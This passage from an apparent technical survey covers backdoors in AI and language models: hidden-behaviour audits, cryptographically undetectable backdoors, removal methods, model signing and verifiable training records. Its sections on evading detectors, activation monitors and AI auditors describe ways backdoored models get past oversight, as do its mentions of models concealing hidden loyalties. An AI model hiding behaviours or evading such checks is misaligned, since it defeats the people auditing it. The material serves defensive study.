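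AuditBench, released in 2026 by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, is a broader test with 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret loyalties to particular countries, and does not reveal it when asked directly. The researchers gave an AI investigator different sets of tools and measured how often it identified the behaviour. Some tools produced useful evidence on their own but did not help the investigator, which might fail to use them or misread their results. The investigator did best with tools that used other models to generate varied prompts. These tools need only black-box access. Tools that read activations helped in some cases.

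AuditBench also confirms that an audit's success depends on how the model was trained. The investigator found hidden behaviours more easily in models trained on invented documents than in models trained on examples of the behaviour. Marks and colleagues had relied heavily on invented documents, so other hidden objectives may be harder to find than theirs.

### When the attacker knows the detector

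Microsoft recommends that companies routinely use frontier agents to check models. ITPro quotes Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, as objecting that catching experimental edits doesn't show reliable detection "against an attacker designing around the scanner". He also said that Microsoft's article gave no detection rates. The paper does give them, but its tests don't include an attacker trying to avoid detection.

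Zeng and colleagues provide a mathematical reason why it might be difficult to hide an edit. Suppose that an attacker uses one neuron for each token of the payload. Let g, u and d be the gate, up and down vectors of an edited neuron, and let h₁, …, h_P be the model's states as it writes the payload's P tokens. In a simplified version of the last layer, every edited neuron satisfies

|g| |u| |d| ≥ γ / √(|h₁|⁴ + … + |h_P|⁴),

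where γ measures how strong and distinct the neurons' contributions are. A backdoor with strong, distinct contributions therefore can't make all three vectors of an edited neuron very short. But if the attacker spreads the same effect over more neurons, the guaranteed minimum applies only to the largest product and falls in proportion to their number. The actual lengths might not fall as far. Zeng and colleagues used 60 neurons in their experiment with several agent formats, but the checkpoints in the detection tests had only six or seven.

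The paper also includes a variant of the attack that might weaken one of the five measures, the alignment between gate and up vectors. This alignment is a useful sign because the edited models in the detection tests all began with identical gate and up vectors. In a separate experiment on two of the base models, the researchers started from the neurons' original vectors instead. The attack still succeeded in 78% to 98% of cases, but they did not run the detector on these models.

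Direct attempts at evasion have had mixed results. Tanveer reports nine attempts to plant a backdoor while keeping the changes to the weights inconspicuous, and none produced the complete payload. Each attempt stopped after 2,000 or 5,000 steps, and he warns that they don't show what a more determined attacker could achieve. Luke Bailey and colleagues had more success against activation monitors in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024). Their attacks often cut a probe's detection rate for harmful cases from 100% to 0%, while still getting harmful answers 90% of the time. On a more complex task, writing database queries, evasion made the model perform worse.

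An attacker can also use the same AI auditor as the recipient. Opus 5.5 called 41% of the edited checkpoints clean, so an attacker who made several different versions would need an average of about 2.4 attempts to get one past it. Whether that version would also pass the recipient's audit depends on how consistent the auditor is. If its verdicts vary at random between sessions, a recipient who ran three audits could catch about 92% of the edits, but would also flag about 6% of clean models. If the auditor always makes the same mistake about the same checkpoint, repeating the audit doesn't help. Zeng and colleagues ran each auditor only once per checkpoint, so their results don't show how consistent the verdicts are.

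Routine audits are more practical for an organisation with a few important models than for a public site. Auditing the 3.27 million repositories that Düzgün scanned on Hugging Face would take up to 6.5 million hours of agent time, at two hours each. A site could first run a weight detector that needs little compute and send only the flagged models to an agent. But if the detector flagged 10% of clean models, as in the Lazarus test, the agents would still have more than 300,000 to examine, and they would never examine a model whose backdoor the detector had missed.

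## What cannot be detected, and removal without detection

Every detector described so far misses some backdoors, and better methods may catch more. But for certain kinds of model, cryptographers have proved that no practical detector can work, as long as standard cryptography is secure. A recipient may still be able to remove a backdoor that it can't detect.

### A definition of undetectable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines the idea precisely. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can find a slight change to any application, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, that makes the classifier approve it. Any application can be turned into a trigger this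 way, so the backdoor doesn't depend on a single trigger phrase.

Let h be a model from the honest training procedure and h̃ one from the backdoored procedure. A test A is any program that examines a model and outputs 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test satisfies

|P[A(h̃) = 1] − P[A(h) = 1]| ≤ a negligible amount.

"Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Negligible" means the gap shrinks faster than any fixed power of the key length grows as the attacker uses longer keys.

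The two probabilities in the definition are a detector's detection rate d and its false positive rate f. If they are almost equal, a detector that catches 90% of backdoored models also flags about 90% of clean ones. When d = f, the earlier formula for the proportion of flags that are correct gives π, the share of models that were backdoored to begin with, so a flag provides no information about whether a model is backdoored.

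The definition of undetectability has a black-box version and a white-box version. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) notes that the white-box guarantee is strictly stronger, because a tester who can read the weights can also run any black-box test.

### A backdoor locked with a digital signature

The black-box construction uses digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update is theirs. The signer produces signatures with a private key and publishes a second key that anyone can use to check them. Nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the private key.

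In the construction, the model contains a signature checker that runs alongside its normal calculation. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is invalid, as it is for almost every ordinary input, the model gives its normal answer. If the signature is valid, the checker replaces that answer with the attacker's. To activate the backdoor, the attacker signs the message part and hides the signature in small changes to the rest of the input.

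If forging a signature takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, a common security target, a tester trying a billion inputs per second would need around 10²² years to find a trigger. Choosing inputs more cleverly doesn't help, because a method that found a trigger efficiently could also forge signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the construction works on any classifier, assuming only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most modern cryptography depends on them.

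The backdoor is also non-replicable, so seeing inputs that activate it doesn't help anyone make new ones. A defender who blocks each captured trigger gains little, because the attacker can keep signing new ones. An outsider who finds an old trigger in a log can't take over the backdoor without the private key.

Someone with white-box access might notice the signature checker by reading the weights, since the construction doesn't hide it. They still couldn't find an input that activates it.

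### Hiding a backdoor from someone who can read the weights

The same paper proves white-box undetectability for much simpler models. The main one, random Fourier features, has a single hidden layer. The training procedure draws that layer's weights at random and then learns only how to combine its outputs. The attacker follows this procedure on the agreed data, except that they draw the weights from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. Adding the secret to an input flips the sign of every feature, which reverses the classification.

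Telling the altered weights from properly random ones would require solving a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe is hard. A similar construction for another one-layer network relies instead on the difficulty of finding a hidden pattern in noisy data. Both backdoors are easy to copy because the attacker adds the same secret to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can recover the secret by subtraction.

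Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the backdoor in the random Fourier features model gives its owner no real advantage, because someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that mislead the model at least as well. Their own construction covers deep networks and gives the trainer an advantage that nobody else can efficiently match. The trainer knows a secret change that, when added to any input, makes the input very different but leaves the output almost the same. In a security system, this could make something dangerous look harmless.

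This backdoor is statistically undetectable. The weights come from almost the same distribution with or without it, so even unlimited computing power barely helps a tester detect it. Honest models of this type also contain pairs of very different inputs with nearly identical outputs, but no one can find them efficiently. The only difference is that the dishonest trainer already knows some of these pairs.

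Even with this guarantee, if the first layer compresses n input numbers into m, the best possible test can still have an advantage of roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With a hundredfold compression, that is about 0.1, which is small but not negligible. The guarantee applies only if the first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes and the later layers don't greatly magnify or shrink differences between inputs. Language models normally learn their first layer, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

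### Obfuscated networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to any training method followed by obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. A supplier might have an honest reason to obfuscate a model, such as protecting trade secrets or private training data.

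The proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form of program obfuscation. If two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. This hides the signature checker that a reader of the weights might otherwise notice, and the resulting backdoor is white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

Applying this to language models requires another step, because text has no last digits to adjust. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that the attacker has a steganographic function, which hides a message (here, the signature) inside ordinary-looking text.

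Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. Bogdanov and colleagues note that known methods of indistinguishability obfuscation are far too inefficient for practical use, and that the honest models used for comparison must also be obfuscated. A supplier that delivered an obfuscated network today would stand out, and the recipient could refuse it.

### What the theorems mean for an audit

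By the black-box theorem, a recipient with only query access to a model can't rule out a backdoor, no matter how many prompts it tries or how well it chooses them. A supplier's offer of unlimited test queries therefore can't replace access to the weights or evidence about how the model was made.

For the models that the white-box theorems cover, reading all the weights isn't enough to detect a backdoor. Repeating the training doesn't reveal it either if the supplier chose the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers, or that several servers generate them jointly so that only one server needs to be honest. Proving that training followed the agreed procedure would still take the supplier considerably more computation than the training itself.

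These theorems prove that an attacker can build certain undetectable backdoors. They do not show that every backdoor is undetectable, or that backdoors in today's language models are undetectable to someone with the weights. Lazarus and the poisoned adapters left measurable traces because their makers used ordinary methods with no cryptographic protection. But the theorems do rule out an efficient scanner that is guaranteed to find every backdoor in every model.

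### Payloads that nobody can elicit without the key

A recipient might detect something odd in a model and still be unable to trigger the hidden behaviour. In 2024 Andis Draguns and colleagues built such "unelicitable" backdoors for language models by writing a cryptographic check into the weights. Password systems similarly store a scrambled version of each password, so they can check what someone enters, but a thief who copies the file can't easily work out the original. The weights can likewise recognise a trigger without containing it in readable form. Trigger reconstruction would fail on such a model, although an unusual structure in the weights might still reveal the backdoor.

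Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only poison training data can't get this protection. If training on labelled examples teaches a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure and get a working copy of the trigger rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's own training will fail too.

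Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules that depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the secret made the rule cryptographically hard to learn.

The theorem assumes that the defender already has representative inputs that activate the backdoor. A recipient testing a new model has none, so the theorem helps mainly after an incident, when logs may contain such inputs. It also covers only backdoors that enter through the labels of training examples. Someone who publishes poisoned web pages is therefore much more limited than a supplier or insider who can change the weights directly.

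### Backdoor defence as a game

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask an easier question of the defender. Instead of judging the whole model, the defender sees one particular input and has to decide whether it is a trigger. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from some known class of functions.
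2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

Defence is possible because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose both functions after seeing the trigger, they could make the honest pair and the backdoored pair look exactly alike, and the defender could only guess.

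With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(ε · VC)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way.

The winning method trains new functions on the suspect function's answers. Each new function is trained on a random sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs, so its sample has at most about a one-in-five chance of including any altered answer. The defender runs many of these functions on the suspicious input and takes the majority answer. If that differs from the suspect function's answer, the input is probably a trigger.

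A rarer trigger is harder to find by testing, but in this formula a smaller ε helps the defender, because a function with one very isolated exception is unlike anything the new functions would learn. The exception has to be extremely rare, though, because the VC dimension of a large network is typically at least about as large as its number of weights. For a billion weights and ε = 10⁻⁸, the product of the VC dimension and ε is already about 10, and the guarantee is no better than a coin toss.

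Limited computing power creates a second gap. The general method takes exponential time, so it would be useless for a large model. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast defence exists whenever there is a fast way to learn the class from examples. They also prove that, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no fast defence does noticeably better than guessing for general logic circuits of moderate size. In that case the defender has the information needed to spot the trigger, but no practical calculation can extract it.

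Defence can also be easier than learning, as it is for decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions. If inputs are uniformly random, about one in a billion reaches any particular endpoint 30 questions deep. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, those at least that deep together receive at most about one input in a million. A backdoor that changes very few answers has to use deep endpoints like these, so the defender only needs to check how deep the suspicious input's endpoint is.

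Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, because it examines how the function reached its answer. They hope similar checks could one day catch an AI system that behaves well only when it recognises that it is in training. A defence based on learning is less convincing for such a system, since a similar learning process would have produced the problem. The game is also an imperfect model of that case, because the trigger may not be chosen at random. However, a developer has information that the defender in the game lacks, including the training data. In the paper's circuit example, knowing the original cryptographic key used to make the function would expose the trigger at once.

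### Removing a backdoor without looking for it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents methods that remove a backdoor whether or not anyone can detect it. The paper compares this to handwashing, which people do without checking for germs because it does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from earlier work on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose that a program P adds and subtracts numbers, wrapping around at some maximum, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks P for x + u and y − u, and asks it to add the two results, which cancels u. All three answers are right with probability 0.85³, or about 61%. Repeating this 101 times with new values of u and taking the most common answer reduces the chance of an error to about 1%, without the user ever learning which inputs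 were faulty.

The same approach works on a suspect model when the correct answers have a known structure. If they follow a linear function, they change at a constant rate along any straight line. To get an answer for an input x*, the defender picks two other points on a line through x*, each uniformly random on its own. The model is accurate on most random points, so both answers are probably good, and the defender uses them to calculate the answer at x*. Repeating this and taking the median removes the remaining bad answers. The method works even if the attacker has corrupted x* and everything near it, because it doesn't rely on the model's answers there.

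This reduces accuracy. With n input numbers, the basic method guarantees an error below δ only if the model's error on most inputs is below δ/(20n). With 100 input numbers, that is 1/2,000 of the error allowed in the final answer. For polynomials of degree d, the error can grow by a factor of order (nd²)^d, which is about 160,000 for 100 input numbers and degree 2, ignoring constants.

Another method produces a complete clean model. It works when the correct answers depend on a limited number of strong patterns, as in small decision trees. The defender uses the suspect model only to identify the important patterns, then measures their strength on trusted data. An attacker can't remove a strong pattern without making the model noticeably inaccurate, so the defender gets essentially the same clean model whether or not the suspect model has a backdoor.

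These methods need only black-box access and assume nothing about the attacker's honesty. The model must be accurate, which the defender can check on a modest random sample. The main limits are that the correct answers must have one of these structures and that the guarantees require uniformly random inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues show that when the correct answers have no structure, removing a backdoor in this way takes about as much data as training a new model. Nobody knows of a suitable structure for the answers of a general-purpose language model.

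The 2022 paper describes a simpler repair, which is to run the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and average the answers. This neutralises a backdoor if the changes that trigger it are much smaller than the noise. An attacker who knows the noise level can use larger changes, or corrupt the model's answers for all inputs close to a given one. Adding more noise also makes the model's ordinary answers worse.

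### Practical repairs

Practical methods of removing backdoors from neural networks lack such guarantees. Each relies on some difference between the backdoor and the rest of the model, so a backdoor without that difference tends to survive.

| Method | What the recipient does | Cost to ordinary performance | What is likely to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | Switches off neurons that stay inactive on trusted inputs | Small at first, then rises as more neurons go | A backdoor that shares neurons with ordinary work |
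| Further fine-tuning | Trains the model on trusted data | Usually small, but the model can lose skills missing from the data | A backdoor whose trigger never appears in the data |
| Distillation | Trains a separate clean model on the suspect model's answers | The new model is often weaker | A preference that affects ordinary answers |
| Merging | Averages the weights with those of related models | Depends on how compatible the models are | A backdoor in the base model they share |
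| Retraining from a trusted checkpoint | Returns to an earlier saved copy and repeats the later training | Little, if the training data are still available | Anything already in the checkpoint or the reused data |

**Pruning.** In 2018 Kang Liu and colleagues combined pruning with fine-tuning on image and speech models. In the best cases the attack success rate fell to 0%, while ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.4%. They also showed that an attacker who expected pruning could move the backdoor into neurons the model needed. More recent results can be much worse. Against BadBone, for example, pruning ruined the model.

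Pruning should work better against Lazarus, which hides in dormant neurons, because removing any one of the edited neurons would probably break the harmful command. This is an inference from how the attack works, and an attacker could respond by using spare copies.

**Further fine-tuning.** Ordinary clean training weakens some of the backdoors described earlier and leaves others at full strength. In an extreme case, Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 paper shows, with a proof, how to rebuild any network so that gradient descent, the usual method of training, never changes it. A recipient would notice if training had no effect on the whole model, but most natural versions of the signature checker are also unchanged by gradient descent, and the rest of the model could go on learning around it.

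More targeted training does better in published tests. BEEAR, a 2024 method by Yi Zeng and colleagues, searches for small changes to a language model's internal activity that bring out unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite them. It cut the success rate of one group of backdoors from above 95% to below 1%, and that of a backdoor that produced malicious code from 47% to 0%, with no reported loss of usefulness. The defender has to describe the unwanted behaviour in advance, so a payload that nobody thought of could remain. CROW, which Nay Myat Min and colleagues presented in 2025, trains the model to keep its internal activity changing smoothly from layer to layer, because a triggered backdoor tends to disrupt that smoothness. This doesn't require a description of the unwanted behaviour, and it substantially reduced attack success on models of 7 to 13 billion parameters.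 A backdoor designed to keep those changes smooth would be a harder test.

Distillation trains a new model on the suspect model's answers. If the prompts don't contain the trigger, the suspect model never produces the payload, so the new model has no examples of it to copy. This protects well against a backdoor triggered by a rare phrase but poorly against a loyalty or disposition, which the new model can pick up from ordinary answers, as in subliminal learning.

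In a 2025 study, Bruce Lee and colleagues trained a model to suppress unwanted knowledge, then distilled it into a partly randomised copy of itself. In the strongest setting, the knowledge was as hard to recover as if they had retrained the model from scratch on filtered data, and the process used 60% to 80% as much computing power as retraining. They tested small models and unwanted knowledge rather than hidden triggers, so the figure is only a rough guide to the computing power needed to remove a backdoor.

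**Merging.** Suppose that k models come from the same base weights θ₀ and that fine-tuning changed model i by dᵢ. Their average is

θ₀ + (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k)/k.

When a recipient averages k models fine-tuned from the same base, a backdoor that exists only in one model's fine-tuning changes shrinks to 1/k of its original size and may stop working, while a backdoor in the shared base keeps its full size. In 2024 Ansh Arora and colleagues reported that merging reduced attack success by about 75% on average in language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The same year, Jinghuai Zhang and colleagues published BadMerging, an attack on image models designed to survive the averaging. Merging can also spread a backdoor if the recipient adds a compromised model to a set of clean ones.

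**Retraining from a trusted checkpoint.** This is the most dependable of the five methods if the recipient knows when the fault entered. A company that fine-tuned a clean public model on bad data can return to the public model and redo the fine-tuning in a few hours. If the pre-training data was poisoned, there may be no clean checkpoint, and retraining then costs about as much as building the model again. The new run must also leave out the poisoned data, which may be fewer than 100 examples.

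Combining methods may catch more, but it doesn't guarantee that they will catch everything. Bogdanov and colleagues mention a 2026 backdoor for image classifiers that withstood several post-training defences in its developers' own tests.

### Discard or repair

A recipient can judge a repair properly only if it knows the trigger. It can then compare how the system responds to the trigger before and after the repair. If the payload doesn't appear in 300 varied tests with the trigger, the trigger works less than about 1% of the time, at 95% confidence. Even then, the supplier could have planted a second backdoor with another trigger. Without a known trigger, a successful repair and a failed one look the same. The Sleeper Agents experiment showed that training can remove the visible symptoms while leaving the real trigger working.

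The decision also depends on what a replacement costs. Let R be the extra cost of replacing the model instead of repairing it, H the harm if a backdoor activates, and p the additional chance of that harm if the recipient keeps the repaired model. Repair is cheaper on average only if

pH < R.

If replacement costs an extra $200,000 and the possible harm is $50 million, p must be below 0.4%. No measured result for a practical repair supports a figure that low against an unknown backdoor.

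Replacing a downloaded public model usually takes a few hours, so the recipient should discard the suspect copy and install a verified one. For an expensive custom model, retraining from a trusted checkpoint is the better choice if one exists. Repair makes most sense for an accidental fault with a known trigger, or for a model whose mistakes can do little harm. A recipient that discards a model should still keep an isolated copy and its logs. If the trigger is discovered later, Kaneko's result suggests that enough recorded examples could let investigators reconstruct a rule planted through poisoned data and search for it in other models trained on the same data.

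## Signatures, bills of materials and records of training

A recipient that replaces a suspect model with a clean copy needs a way to tell which copy is clean. Records of a model's origin can help even when nobody can detect a backdoor. However, each kind of record covers only part of a model's history and is no more reliable than the person or machine that produced it.

### How a signature shows that a file is unchanged

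A hash function reduces a file of any size to a short number. SHA-256, the usual choice for models, produces a 256-bit number. Changing a single weight gives a completely different result. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash as a given one, and trial and error would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

A matching hash proves little if it came from the same place as the file. Someone who alters a model can publish the new hash beside it, and Tanveer notes that a checksum supplied with a malicious model does not establish that the model is harmless. A digital signature solves part of this problem by tying the hash to a key:

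1. The supplier computes the hash of every file in the delivery and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. The supplier signs the manifest with its private key.
3. The recipient computes the hashes of the files that arrived and compares them with the manifest.
4. The recipient uses the supplier's public key to check that the signature fits the manifest.

If both checks succeed, the files have not changed since somebody with the private key signed them. If an attacker alters the weights, their hash no longer matches the manifest, and changing the manifest to match invalidates the signature.

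The recipient still has to know whose key it is. A certificate from an authority the recipient trusts can establish who owns the key. Anyone can make a self-signed certificate in any name, so if two deliveries verify against the same one, that on its own shows only that the same key signed both.

No step in this procedure examines what the model does. A supplier can therefore sign a backdoored model, or weights that an insider altered before signing, and the signature will still be valid.

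### Model signing in practice

The main standard for signing models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature kept in a separate file, so a publisher can sign a model without repackaging it. One signature can cover the weights, configuration, tokenizer and datasets. The publisher can sign with a company's existing keys, a self-signed certificate, a bare key or Sigstore.

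Sigstore is a free signing service that lets publishers sign models without having to guard a private key for years. The publisher logs in with an existing account, and the service issues a certificate that names the account and expires within minutes. A public log records the signature. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the recipient then specifies which identity it expects and which login provider should have confirmed it. A thief who takes over the account can also sign models, but the real owner may notice those signatures in the log.

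According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the specification, says Google's Kaggle is also adopting it. NGC and Kaggle are both much smaller than Hugging Face.

NVIDIA tells customers to download the model, the signature and the public certificate from the same catalogue. An attacker who controlled that service could replace all three, and the signature check would still succeed. A customer can guard against this by using a certificate saved from an earlier download or obtained from another source.

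A signature covers only the files in the manifest. Several parts of a working system often fall outside it:

- **Chat templates.** A GGUF file contains its template, so a signature on the file covers both. But the signature usually has to come from the volunteer who made the file, not from the model's original developer. Fogel and colleagues found no equivalent in the open-model world of the build guarantees that exist for ordinary software templates and code.
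- **Adapters.** An adapter from another publisher needs its own signature. Even if both the base model and the adapter have valid signatures, nobody may have signed or tested the combination.
- **Later additions.** An agent's memory, skills and plugins arrive after delivery.

The recipient should also refuse any file that is missing from the manifest. An extra loading script would leave every listed hash intact.

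Signing would have given limited protection against Mir2k, the Hugging Face account that replaced harmless templates with malicious ones, because the account's owner could have signed both versions. A recipient who had recorded the first version's hash would at least have noticed the change.

### Build records

A signature identifies who released a file, while a build record describes how somebody made it. The leading framework is Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), which has four levels for builds:

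- Level 0 requires nothing.
- Level 1 requires a record of how the file was built, but the record may be unsigned and easy to forge.
- Level 2 requires a hosted build service that generates and signs the record.
- Level 3 requires the service to isolate each build and keep the signing key out of reach of the people and scripts that control the build.

The record is an attestation, a signed statement that pairs a file's hash with a claim about the file. Here the claim lists the build service, inputs and settings. For a model, the "build" might be a training run, a merge or a compression step.

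At level 3, an insider who edits the finished weights on another machine can't produce a valid build record for them. But if the insider gets the edit accepted as an official build step, the service will record it accurately and sign the result. Somebody then has to read the record and question the step. The record shows only what the build service ran, so it can list a poisoned dataset with a correct hash.

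### Bills of materials

An AI bill of materials lists what went into a system. The two common formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the software security organisation OWASP. SPDX has separate sections for AI models and datasets, whose fields include training methods, known limitations and how the data were collected. CycloneDX can include a model card, which describes a model's design, training data, intended use and test results.

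The supplier usually writes the bill of materials, and the recipient has to trust it. Sharif points out in a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that both formats document lineage without cryptographically verifying it. The supplier can sign the list, though. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean explains to the signing tool's developers that signatures, SLSA records and bills of materials can all use the same format for signed statements. A signature shows who made the claims, so the supplier can't later deny making them, but it doesn't prove that they're true.

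A useful bill of materials has to include much more than the name of the base model. Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don't have passports*, suggest recording merges, major datasets, the models that generated synthetic data or scored outputs, and everyone who can still access or update the system. The entry on synthetic data matters because of subliminal learning. NVIDIA, for example, has documented its use of Alibaba's Qwen models to generate training data, and a list of inherited weights alone would not show that influence.

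Bills of materials are most useful after someone discovers a fault. An organisation that learns of a poisoned dataset can search its bills of materials for every model trained on that dataset. Without them, it would have to ask each supplier and wait for an answer.

### Inferring a model's lineage from its weights

Many models arrive with no reliable record. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that companies rarely record how they alter the models they download. Cisco's toolkit, published in April 2026, estimates from the model files whether two models share an origin.

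Cisco describes two stages. The tool first compares the models' configurations, which can settle clear cases without loading any weights. If the result is ambiguous, it compares the weights in five ways. One of them takes matching lists of weights a and b from the two models and calculates their cosine similarity,

(a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is close to 1 for a lightly modified copy and close to 0 for independently trained models. Others examine the vectors that represent tokens and the small normalization layers, both of which change little during fine-tuning. The tool combines the results into a score between 0 and 1. It can also compare one model with a database of about 150 base models.

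The tool misclassified four of the 111 pairs of models in Cisco's own test. All four involved drastic changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with four layers. Cisco's description implies that all four were related pairs, which would mean the tool found 51 of 55 related pairs and wrongly matched none of the 56 unrelated ones. The true rate of false matches could still be as high as about 5%. None of the categories Cisco lists involved a deliberate attempt to disguise a model's ancestry.

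Cisco and the company VAIL later applied the method to NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which started from Qwen weights. Qwen models made up 12.0% of the catalogue but 20.9% of the closest matches for Nemotron models with documented Qwen ancestry, and none of those for models built on Meta's Llama. Chang and colleagues treat similarity as evidence of shared lineage but not proof of it, because shared data or similar training can also make models alike. One of the Qwen descendants is Nemotron-Terminal-8B, which Zeng and colleagues edited in their Lazarus tests.

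That edited model would probably receive almost the same lineage score as the clean one. The tool is designed to recognise a model even after fine-tuning, so small changes, including malicious ones, have little effect on the score. It can still help by identifying the right base model, so that the two sets of weights can be compared directly.

### Proving what data a model learned from

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) introduced the proof of training data in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The trainer gives a verifier the training data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and checkpoints saved during training. The verifier then checks whether that data produced the model's weights.

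Repeating the whole run would be the obvious test, but a government that did this for every developer would need as much computing power as all of them combined. Choi and colleagues therefore use a cheaper test based on memory. For an example d and a checkpoint W, they define

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen examples − loss on d.

A model's memorization of a training example normally peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it, then fades. The peak is missing if the trainer invented the checkpoints or skipped the data. The verifier has to test only about 1% of the examples.

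The protocol also derives the starting weights and the data order from a hash of the whole dataset. If a dishonest trainer later changes one example to hide what it trained on, the required order changes completely and no longer matches the checkpoints.

The memory test can't reveal secret additions, because the verifier doesn't know which examples to test. To look for those, the verifier repeats short segments of training and measures how far the result is from the reported checkpoint. Even honest results don't match exactly, because hardware differs, so the verifier has to allow some error, and a small edit to the weights can fall within that margin. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect inserted backdoors or small additions of data. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, which is a very small addition to the training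 data.

### Why exact retraining is difficult

Computers store most numbers approximately, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a large sum among thousands of threads, and different GPU models split it differently. These small differences grow over many training steps. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) cites a case in which the same training run differed by 2.9% in accuracy on different platforms.

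Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, found a way to make the results match exactly. The trainer calculates at higher precision than the model needs and rounds after each layer, which removes most of the differences. But when a value lies close to a rounding boundary, one GPU may round it up and another down, so the trainer records the direction and the auditor copies it. The auditor needed at most about 25 of these corrections per training step.

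With this method, three types of GPU produced identical weights for an image model with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. If the auditor's weights differ from the trainer's, they can find the first disputed checkpoint by repeatedly halving the interval, which takes about 10 comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints. A judge can then repeat only the short stretch of training that led to that checkpoint.

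A dishonest trainer could choose some rounding directions to its advantage. Srivastava and colleagues argue that it could select only among slightly different models, all trained on the agreed data, and couldn't insert a backdoor of its choice. They leave the full effect of this manipulation to future research. Another drawback is storage, since the logs for the language model took about 18 MB per step, or 1.8 TB for a run of 100,000 steps.

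*Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces the exact matrix arithmetic of NVIDIA's GPUs on ordinary processors. An auditor needs to know which GPU the trainer used but doesn't need to own one, and the trainer doesn't have to change its software.

### A signed record of every training step

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) move most of the work of checking a training run to the trainer. A checking program runs alongside the training and writes a signed entry for every update, with a hash of the data and compact summaries of the weights before and after. Each entry depends on the previous one, so nobody can remove or replace an entry unnoticed. The program also repeats a random 1% or so of the updates to check the results.

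The program summarises a table of weights W with little computation by multiplying it by a fixed, narrow table Q and hashing the product. A change Δ to W goes undetected only if ΔQ = 0. Because Q is random, a change to only a few weights in a row of W almost never satisfies this. Liu and Sharma also tried to construct larger undetectable changes, using a model with 100 million parameters, and the summary detected every one they report.

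If the program repeats a share p of the updates and k of them used undeclared data, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a check has a 1% chance of catching any one poisoned update, it would catch poison spread over 250 updates about 92% of the time, but poison in a single update only 1% of the time. Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents total about 420,000 tokens, so they would all fit into one update of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run, which used 491,520 tokens per update. It isn't clear that poison concentrated this way would still work, but Liu and Sharma tested detection only on attacks spread evenly over the run.

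The method also assumes that the trainer can't forge or alter the checking program, even though it runs on the trainer's own machine. The program relies on obfuscation to prevent this, and cryptographers broke an early design of this kind, which Liu and Sharma cite, soon after its publication. This makes the assumption a serious one when the supplier is the suspect.

A valid training record proves that the model learned from the declared data, but the data itself may be poisoned. A recipient could still use the record after an incident to check whether a particular document was in the training data.

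### Mathematical proofs and secure hardware

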